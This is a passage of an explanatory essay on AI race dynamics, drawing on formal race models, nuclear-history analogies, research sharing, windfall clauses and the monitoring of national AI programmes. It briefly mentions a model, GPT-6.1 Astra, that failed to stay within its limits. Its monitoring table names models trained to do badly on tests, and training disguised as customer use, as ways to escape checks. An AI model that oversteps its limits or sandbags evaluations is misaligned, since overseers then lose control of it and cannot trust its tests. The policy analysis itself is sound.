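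The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties and does not cover how fast companies should develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because companies would gain as much from speeding up as before. It could lower the danger in other ways, such as by leading companies to do more safety work. If all three companies in the model raised the share of compute they spend on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The chance would fall further if they did not respond by spending all their remaining compute on capability research. With the same safety work and a common limit on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

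This is a good argument for treating the accord as incomplete, but the model leaves out the accord's most direct way of slowing a company down. An auditor might find a serious problem that leads a board committee to delay an AI model. How often that happens will depend on how independent the auditors are and whether anyone listens to them. The accord does not require companies to publish the audit results, so outsiders may never find out.

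An agreement on speed would also raise legal problems, because competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Gan notes that even the planned meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Companies that want a common limit may need the government to impose one. A rule that binds everyone lets a company be careful without falling behind. Amodei has asked for legal limits on speed, and Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support such rules for selfish reasons.

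### When safety helps a company compete

A developer can sometimes be both careful and successful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, describe the usual reasons companies make safe products. Customers will pay more for a product they trust. A harmful one can damage a company's reputation, lead to lawsuits or bring stricter regulation. Employees may also refuse to work on something they consider dangerous.

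The case for safety is even stronger for AI agents, because a business that lets an agent use its computers needs to know that the agent will not break into somebody else's. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its limits was a safety problem that would also have made the model a worse product. Anthropic says it introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 at a reasonable cost to the company, and it remained one of the leading developers afterwards.

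Careful companies can also influence their competitors. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". So far it has worked best for measures that slow development only slightly. No rival matched Anthropic's promise to pause, and Anthropic eventually withdrew it.

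Being first may also be less valuable than the models assume. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants to a market can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some studies find this advantage often outweighs the benefits of being first. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, finds that competition can push firms to release AI too early but can also make them wait while rivals discover the risks. If the race has no finishing line, a company that loses its lead through caution may win it back later.

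These commercial incentives can make everyday products safer, but they do little to prevent a loss of control, which is the greatest danger. Customers cannot easily judge how safe an advanced model is, and many of the people it could harm are not customers. A company may also use a powerful model for its own research without selling it, so customers have no chance to reject it. Lawsuits are little help because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue if humanity went extinct.

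### Why only nine countries have the bomb

The number of competitors can stay much lower than people expect. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal.

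Several things kept down the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Producing enriched uranium or plutonium was difficult and expensive, and many governments decided a bomb was not worth the trouble. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. In the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up secret weapons work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members help with nuclear energy if they renounced the bomb and accepted inspections. After India tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied, exporting countries agreed on tighter controls. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

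The cost of chips and data centres similarly limits how many companies can compete at the frontier of AI. The leaders could also sell other countries reliable access to their best models, which, like American nuclear protection, would give those countries less reason to build their own. But AI's commercial value gives companies a reason to enter the race that no nuclear state had. The treaty's central bargain would also be harder to repeat, because the same AI model might both write software for a business and help build a more dangerous successor.

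Limiting the number of nuclear states did not stop the two leading ones from racing. Similarly, a careful AI developer with only one serious rival would still face strong pressure to hurry if it thought that rival's victory would be a disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when two teams each see the other's victory that way, the chance that their race ends in an actual disaster is still 50 per cent.

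## What sharing research would change

Nuclear states gave away some of their knowledge on purpose and lost some to spies, with very different results. AI developers can share methods that make AI more capable, methods that make it safer, finished models, or the gains from success, such as profits. Each kind of sharing affects a race differently, though writers often call them all "openness".

### How sharing changes the leader's choice

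A version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which every team knows how capable the others are, helps to separate these effects. Let Δ be the leader's margin in capability over the runner-up, *e* the enmity between them, and *s* the leader's level of safety. The runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so it can expect to gain at most that much. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety only to that level without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same result, that the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

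The table starts with an enmity of 1 and a lead that makes up for 30 per cent of the delay complete safety would cause. It adds one assumption to the model, that better safety methods can reduce the delay from each precaution.

| What developers share | Assumed effect | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 70% |
| Capability methods | The lead halves | 85% |
| Finished models | The lead disappears | 100% |
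| Safety methods | Precautions cost half as much | 40% |
| Safety methods that also reveal capability methods | Precautions cost half as much and the lead halves | 70% |
| Gains from success | Enmity halves | 40% |

The percentages are only illustrations, but they show that sharing safety research makes the winner safer only if it reduces how much caution slows a developer down by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

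### Bostrom's case for and against openness

In 2017 most leading AI companies published much of their research, and OpenAI had made openness part of its identity. That year, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom asked whether such openness was good for the world in the long run. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as quickly as possible.

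Bostrom expected openness to speed up progress, because anyone can use a published idea without repeating the work behind it. A rule that forced everyone to publish might still reduce spending on research, since inventors would find it harder to profit. But copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom therefore thought that such a rule could speed up or slow down progress, but that a single developer who chose to publish basic research would probably speed up the field. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, supports his view. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

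Faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom added that safety researchers already published most of their work, so more openness would mainly help the people making AI more capable. He considered this minor compared with the effect on leads.

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom imagined a leader that has a working AI but needs six months to build and test a way of controlling it. If a rival is close behind, the leader can't take those six months, or use a safe version that runs a hundred times more slowly, without losing first place. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the present American lead over China would barely cover a six-month delay, but that the lead might be twice as long as the delay if China could not follow American work. Sharing algorithms would still not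 make the two countries equal, because the United States has far more compute.

Openness also spreads control. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, who said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Krakovna agreed in *Clopen AI* (2016) that people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI. Bostrom accepted that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he thought its effect on who wins depends on what limits progress. If the last step to superintelligence is one clever idea, a small group could read everyone else's work and add it, but if the limit is hardware, openness favours governments and rich companies. The cost of frontier data centres currently suggests that the limit is hardware.

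A world with many powerful AIs would not necessarily be safe either. Developers who build on the same published code may all copy the same flaw, so their systems could fail together instead of keeping one another in check. Bostrom also feared that some future technology might make attack much easier than defence. Each additional independent group that had it would make its use more likely.

Bostrom's most hopeful point was that openness might reduce hostility. A developer that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to cut corners. But this works only if the rival cannot later stop sharing, and Bostrom recognised that a developer can stop publishing when the stakes rise. OpenAI did so in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, design or training methods, citing competition and safety.

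Bostrom's advice depended on what developers would share and when. He supported openness about safety methods as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders may help most with safety, because a developer can fool itself more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He also welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. Publishing capability research long before superintelligence would do little harm, since the knowledge would spread anyway, but publishing it near the end of the race would be riskier. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so the case for publishing capability methods is weaker than it was in 2017.

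### What the Soviet Union learned

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Groves approved the Smyth Report partly to inform the public and partly to show the project's scientists what they could now discuss. It explained the physics and the main ways of producing enriched uranium and plutonium, but left out the design of the bomb and most of the chemistry and metallurgy.

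Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb would work, which was the most important secret. The Smyth Report added which production methods had succeeded, and a Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of a translation in early 1946. Anyone on the Soviet programme could read it, while only a few scientists could read what the spies sent. The first version mentioned that the by-products of fission could "poison" a reactor and slow its reaction. The editors removed this from a later edition, but Soviet readers noticed the deletion and concluded that the problem was important.

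AI developers also show rivals that an approach works just by succeeding with it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with results close to o1's on many tests, and described how it had trained it. Rivals were already working on similar ideas, so OpenAI's release does not explain all of DeepSeek's speed. But knowing that an approach works can save a laboratory months of trying others.

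Spies gave the Soviet Union much more detail than the Smyth Report did. A US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that atomic espionage had saved Moscow at least 18 months, and the historian David Holloway later estimated one to two years. By these estimates, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without spying, instead of four, so spying shortened it by a fifth to a third.

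Espionage saved no more time than this because the Soviet Union also lacked materials. Much of the uranium for its first reactor came from stocks that Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb's design, recalled that this uranium saved about a year. He and his colleagues already had their own design, but they first tested a copy of the American bomb because they knew it would work. Their own bomb, tested in 1951, was lighter and about twice as powerful. Stolen knowledge mostly helped a capable rival with enough money get the bomb sooner.

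The date when a rival catches up mattered less in the nuclear race than it might in an intelligence explosion. The United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, so two more years of monopoly might have changed little. But an AI developer counting on an extra year for safety work could lose its only chance to do that work if a rival caught up sooner.

### When peaceful technology also helps bomb-makers

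Eisenhower tried sharing the benefits instead. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, he proposed an international agency that would help countries use nuclear energy for power, medicine and farming. The United States then supplied research reactors to more than twenty countries, trained foreign scientists and declassified a lot of research. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957.

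The programme also spread knowledge that was useful for weapons. The Canadian reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test used American heavy water. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers had trained at American nuclear facilities. India separated the plutonium using a chemical process that the United States had declassified in the 1950s. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

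Political scientists disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argues that nuclear power programmes have rarely led to the bomb, partly because they attract attention and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Both could be right, because technical help can make a bomb easier to build while the conditions attached to the help make building one less attractive.

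Atoms for Peace often shared benefits by handing over equipment and expertise. An AI developer can avoid some of the risk of doing that by letting a foreign hospital or university use a model over the internet while keeping the model on its own computers, much as a country might export electricity instead of a reactor. The developer can also watch for misuse and cut off access. But this kind of sharing still gives away some knowledge, because users can learn from the model's answers.

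### Released, copied and stolen models

Open-weight models greatly benefit academics, small companies and poorer countries, and they let outside researchers look for flaws that the developer missed. But users can train away many of a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model once people have downloaded it, even if someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release.

The effect on the race depends on who releases the model. A leader that published its best system would give up most of its advantage. A trailing developer that publishes helps everyone further behind to catch up, though the leader's margin over that developer stays the same. A newcomer with enough compute can start from the best open model, only months behind the frontier, so a careful leader may end up with more close rivals.

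A developer can shorten a rival's lead without the rival's consent through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the rival's model. The copy learns much of what the original can do on the kinds of questions asked, and the developer does not have to discover how the original was trained. But the copy may not learn when to refuse, for example if the developer collects only useful answers. The developer may also never test whether the copy behaves safely in unusual situations.

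A rival that stole the model itself would immediately gain all of its capabilities. The theft would not reduce enmity, because the victim would not have chosen to share and would probably become more secretive. Better security, even if imperfect, therefore protects the time available for safety work as well as profits. A company can, for example, limit which employees can reach the model's parameters, limit how fast data can leave the building, and check for customers whose questions look like an attempt to copy the model. These steps need not stop it from publishing its safety research or letting independent experts test its models.

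### Locks for other people's weapons

In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons at bases in Europe, some for use by allied forces. Americans feared "an Ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive. Engineers developed permissive action links (PALs), locks that stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy them for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those held by American troops.

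The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, since a Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech, and American officials let Soviet officials learn how the locks worked in principle. Nobody has shown how much this affected Soviet practice, because Moscow already had reasons to keep tight control of its warheads.

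Even so, Rendall and colleagues think AI developers should follow this example, reasoning that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so any state that finds a way to align one has a reason to publish it. One success could be enough, because other states would probably adopt the method. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might work even if plans to limit AI fail, but they warn that a race would make such cooperation much harder.

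RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It notes that Washington declined to share PALs with Pakistan, partly for fear that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it trusted the locks. Similarly, making AI safer might lead an army to trust it a little more and give it control of weapons while it was still unreliable.

The early PALs were also easier to share than most AI safety methods. An engineer could describe a combination lock without explaining how a warhead worked. Later PALs were built so deeply into the firing system that a full explanation could have revealed parts of the weapon's design. AI safety methods more often resemble these later locks, because many of them change or explain a model's internal workings.

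Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one example. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Safety researchers helped develop the method so that AI would do what people wanted, but it also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. RAND points out that the method can also train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology.

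Tests can also be misused, since a set of problems that measures whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could help train a model to carry them out. In a few cases, research on the inner workings of models has inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

China's researchers would probably discover most of these methods eventually. RAND accepts this but replies that a delay of even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster. That is a reasonable concern about methods that greatly improve a model, but a poor reason to withhold, for example, a warning that a common training method makes models deceptive. Such a warning would help a rival avoid an accident without doing much to help it win.

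Developers can also share findings without handing over their methods or models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other's tests, but neither shared its models' parameters. This shows that close competitors can check each other's work, although it involved two American companies and models already on sale.

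RAND recommends that the United States and China start with topics such as incident reporting, risk management and "red lines" that mark when a model has become too dangerous. American officials could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required in some form. In September 2026 Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's security services, similarly proposed common terms for AI risks, without any sharing of model parameters. Two governments need to mean the same thing by "loss of control" before they can report the same kind of accident to each other or agree on a limit, though shared terms alone would not make a model safer. Early contact can also help later. RAND attributes part of the success with the Soviet Union to earlier meetings between experts, and part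 of the failure with China and Pakistan to the lack of them.

### Sharing the prize

Competitors could also keep their research secret but share what they win. A Windfall Clause is a promise by AI companies to give away much of any extraordinarily large profit. Bova and colleagues added this clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so that the winner donates a share *τ* of the prize to causes that every company values to some extent.

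The promise makes losing less painful because the loser still gets something it values. Bova and colleagues show that if enmity is 1 and the companies value donated money 80 per cent as much as money they keep, giving away a share *τ* of the winnings reduces effective enmity to (1 − *τ*)/(1 − 0.2*τ*) of its earlier level. If the winner gives away half, that is about 0.56. The table applies this to the simplest version of the race model, in which no team knows how capable anyone is.

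| Companies | Chance of disaster without a pledge | Chance if the winner gives away half | Share that would make every company choose complete safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% | 71% |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 92% |

Giving money away can even make the companies better off. With two companies and no pledge, each can expect a quarter of the value of winning safely. If both promise to give away 56 per cent, each can expect about two thirds, because there is no longer a one-in-two chance that a disaster destroys the prize. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they would rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead.

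A company might still prefer to keep its own profits while others make the promise. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company can benefit from the others' promise without making it too. But a single holdout could then block the contract, and that holdout might be in another country.

Making the winner share its windfall is harder. Bova and colleagues recognise that a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal case against it. OpenAI has already changed one promise of this kind. When it set up a for-profit company in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above the limit going to its non-profit parent. In its 2025 restructuring, before anyone had a windfall to share, it dropped the caps and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares instead.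 The non-profit may still receive a great deal of money from those shares.

Bostrom suggests that competitors could own shares in one another. This would be easier to enforce than a promise about the distant future, because each company would own part of its rival from the start. A company that loses a race may be content with money, but a state may fear that the winner will disarm it or overthrow its leaders, and a share of the profits would not protect it from either.

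### One project instead of many

Merging teams could give the leader more time as well as make its rivals less hostile. If five rivals are spread at random over the 12 months behind the leader, the closest is on average two months behind and the second closest is four. By merging with the closest, the leader doubles its average lead without doing any research. The leading American companies are often only weeks apart, so a merger among them might leave a Chinese developer, several months behind, as the closest rival.

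The partners would also have to trust each other. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust, large shared gains, small losses if a partner fails to cooperate, little to gain from cheating, and a shared fear of what happens if everyone defects. A full merger does well on most of these, since a company cannot easily race against a project it belongs to. But two companies that distrust each other might never agree to merge, so Askell and colleagues suggest starting with joint work on particular research and engineering problems.

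In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project is careful, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and a company close to winning has a strong incentive to judge its rivals careless.

The main objection to merging all developers into one project is that no competitor would be left to resist its leaders if they tried to seize power. The same objection applies to a single national project. Bostrom would partly defend a single project, because one coordinated authority could stop anyone from releasing a more dangerous AI. But he distinguishes such an authority from control by a small group. Many countries could in principle govern one project together, if they could dismiss its managers and no single government could take it over.

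Officials faced the same problem in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, on which the Baruch Plan drew, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would still have theirs. Rendall and colleagues note that proposals for an international AI monopoly face some of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan. An AI monopoly would also face another obstacle, because a government that seized a single data centre might find a complete copy of the model there. The partners could divide the model between several sites so that no partner could run it alone, but they would have to keep it divided while thousands of researchers from different countries worked on it.

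## What monitoring national programmes would change

A government that watches a rival's AI programme could learn how capable the rival is or whether the rival has kept a promise to stop. These are easy to confuse because spies, satellites and inspectors can reveal both. But formal models suggest that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, while knowing that it has stopped may allow a race to end.

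### Knowing how capable a rival is

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues compares three cases: no information, where no team knows any team's capability, including its own; private information, where each team knows only its own; and public information, where every team knows everyone's. As before, *n* teams have capabilities between 0 and *µ*, and *e* is the enmity between them.

Under private information, a team's safety depends on its own capability, *x*. If every team follows the same rule, the most capable one wins. A team that cuts its safety slightly might overtake a rival just above it, but it also makes the wins it would have had anyway more dangerous. If safety is a fixed multiple *k* of capability, these effects balance when *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity. The rule is therefore *s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum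 of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with capability 1 takes half of all possible precautions, and a team with capability 2 takes all of them. Weak teams take the most risks because they rarely win and so have little to lose.

Under public information, the leader's safety equals its margin over the second team divided by *e*, as in the earlier comparison of ways to share research. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case.

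| Importance of capability (*µ*) and enmity (*e*) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| *µ* = 6, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| *µ* = 6, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

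A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell when taking more risk would help it win. If it knows only its own, it takes more risk when it is weak. If it also knows its rivals', it can work out exactly how much risk would put it ahead, and the leader has to give up enough safety to remove that temptation. The cases where teams discover a large lead don't make up for this. In the first row, two teams without this information already take every precaution, so discovering a large lead can't make the winner any safer, but discovering a small one makes it less safe.

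Ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and *µ* are both low, as in the middle rows. More teams usually mean more danger, but under private information they can make the race safer when *µ* is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

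Governments and companies test their own systems, so they can't really be completely ignorant of their capabilities. The realistic choice is between private and public information. In the table's example of two bitter rivals, moving from private to public information raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent, a real but fairly small increase. With five teams, it makes almost no difference.

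These results also depend on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager study races in which a lead only improves a team's chances in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They find that when capabilities are revealed, teams that discover they are far apart take fewer risks, since a little more speed would hardly change the result, but teams that discover they are close take more. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more. On this account, better information would probably do more harm among the leading American companies, which are often weeks apart, than between the United States and China, which are several months apart.

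Both papers assume that teams without information hold sensible beliefs about one another, but the missile gap shows that governments may not. A state that overestimates its rival could become more careful if it learned the truth, and the models leave this benefit out. Armstrong and colleagues also mention that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

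At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a model of when competitors stop.

Two firms develop a technology at the same speed. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. If both stop, that risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have already built. A firm that stops cannot restart.

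Suppose that after *t* years of development, further progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.4/(1 + *t*) a year, which is 40 per cent at the start and 10 per cent after three years. Suppose the risk of disaster is always 10 per cent a year. For the first three years, the gain is larger than the risk, so a firm has reason to continue even if its rival stops. After that, the gain is smaller than the risk, so the firm no longer has reason to continue if its rival stops.

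If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond three years. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will notice, find that continuing alone isn't worth the danger, and stop too. The firms don't need a treaty or goodwill to do this, but they still stop too late to be safe, since by then they have already run a 26 per cent risk of disaster.

Competition can still push the technology further than a single firm would take it. If a firm gained only three quarters as much from progress when it had no serious rival, it would stop development after two years. Two competing firms would stop after two to three years, depending on which equilibrium they reached.

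Now suppose the news takes time to arrive. A firm that stops falls behind while its rival, which hasn't yet heard, keeps going, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms carrying on for ever is an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions, the average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay. In the example, one extra year of development would raise the chance of disaster from 26 to 33 per cent.

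A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop, however dangerous the technology became. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh look at a case in which stopping together is already better than continuing. They find three zones of trust:

- With low trust, the firms always race until disaster strikes.
- With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and either outcome can sustain itself.
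- With high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop become very unlikely to race for ever. The chance falls with the square of the odds each gives to the other being willing.

Modest improvements in monitoring can make things worse, even though larger ones help. If a firm would need years to discover that its rival had stopped, waiting for proof would expose it to years of danger, so it might as well stop at once. If it would need only a few months, waiting becomes attractive. But if both firms wait, neither gets the proof it is waiting for. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, while still faster detection restores it. A government that pays for only modest improvements in intelligence may not gain any safety.

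The assumption that nobody can restart matters a great deal. OpenAI resumed paused training within weeks in 2026, and a state could do the same. A country therefore loses less by stopping first, because it can start again if its rival doesn't stop. But a stop that can be reversed is also much less informative. In the model, one reliable signal is enough permanently, while a real monitor would have to keep watching. The Soviet Union secretly prepared its 1961 nuclear tests while the informal moratorium was still in force.

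States can make a promise harder to reverse by destroying what they would need to break it. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 intermediate-range missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Governments could similarly dismantle AI chips or move them to jointly run sites, but their researchers would keep what they had learned.

### Who goes first

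The Baruch Plan failed partly over which country would give something up first. Bernard Baruch, Truman's negotiator, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would take over dangerous nuclear work everywhere and inspect countries for violations, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

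Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto.

Each government had reason to fear the order of steps the other proposed. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have given up its only nuclear advantage without being able to check whether Moscow was building a bomb. The American proposal would have let foreign inspectors map Soviet industry while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied. Washington didn't help its case by testing two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations.

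An agreement on AI would face a similar problem. A freeze now would preserve the American lead in chips and models, so China might want access to chips before it accepted limits. The United States would probably want inspections before it supplied any chips. Because a country can pause and restart AI work, the two could at least exchange small concessions. For example, China could open one data centre to inspectors in return for a limited supply of chips that the United States could cut off.

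The Acheson–Lilienthal Report doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear plants, because the same plant could make fuel for power stations or bombs, and inspectors would have to judge its owner's intentions. If countries were banned from operating such plants, inspectors would only need to find one to prove a violation. Rules for AI could also rely on physical facts. Inspectors could more easily check a ban on unregistered data centres above a certain size than a ban on trying to build superintelligence.

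### What satellites and inspectors missed

Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the two superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air, and Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. Satellites soon made it possible to take such photographs without his permission. The first successful American satellite mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined.

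The United States and the Soviet Union designed their first limits on long-range missiles around what satellites could see. The 1972 agreement counted silos and the launch tubes on submarines. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. But satellites couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals kept growing within the limits. AI developers could respond similarly to a limit on large data centres, by getting more out of the chips they already have.

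More intrusive checks followed as relations improved. The 1987 treaty allowed American inspectors to live near a missile factory at Votkinsk and watch what came out of its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. It took more than forty years after Hiroshima to reach that degree of access.

In countries without nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied on governments to declare their nuclear material, and its inspectors checked that none was missing. This worked poorly against a government with a second, secret programme. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order, while Iraq carried out secret enrichment work in other buildings at the same site. Its main method was to separate uranium with large electromagnets, a Manhattan Project technique that many experts thought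 too outdated for anyone to revive.

The IAEA then gained stronger tools under an agreement introduced in 1997. Countries that accept it let inspectors visit undeclared places and take dust samples, which may contain traces of secret work. A defection also helped to expose Iraq's programme. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan in 1995, Iraq admitted that it had begun a crash effort in 1990 to make a single bomb.

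Monitoring can expose a violation without stopping it. In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused further access, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had given other governments years of warning, but the governments could not agree on how to use it.

The IAEA tries to match its inspections to the speed of possible cheating. It assumes that a country could turn separated plutonium into weapon parts within weeks, so it aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb, within a month. Fudenberg and Koh's model leads to the same reasoning about AI. Monitors who need three months to find a forbidden training run are useful if the run takes a year, but nearly useless if it takes two months.

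### What could be monitored in AI

No single check would be enough, because each misses something.

| What to check | How | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records; checks of location | Smuggled chips and those sold before records began |
| Data centres | Satellite images; inspections | Many small sites, and what a large one is used for |
| Electricity | Grid records; heat seen from above | Sites attached to factories or other heavy users |
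| Training runs | Computer logs; sensors; reruns of samples | Training split into small jobs or disguised as customer use |
| Staff | Interviews; protection for whistleblowers | Work known only to a few loyal people |
| Models | Tests by outsiders | Models kept internal or trained to do badly on tests |

Large data centres are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, networking and cooling can roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of these chips therefore needs about 140 megawatts, enough for some 100,000 American homes. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and public permits to track construction of the biggest sites. A site with 10,000 chips would be easier to hide, because it needs only about 14 megawatts, which is not unusual for a large factory.

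Checking where chips are can be fairly simple. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a message from a server in Singapore within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometres from that server. But a chip that reports its location worries its owner. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in its H20 chips, partly because American lawmakers had proposed fitting chips with tracking. Nvidia denied that the chips contained any way to track or control them.

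Records from American chip companies would also become less useful if China made more of its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips while they tried to build a domestic supply, according to AsiaOne. He thought the companies were many years behind. A lasting system would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as American records.

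Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a full record of the training, and an inspector would repeat a few randomly chosen steps and compare the results with the fingerprints. Sampling makes this practical. If 1 per cent of the work on a company's chips broke the rules and inspectors checked 300 random pieces of it, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But this works only if the chips are on the inspectors' list.

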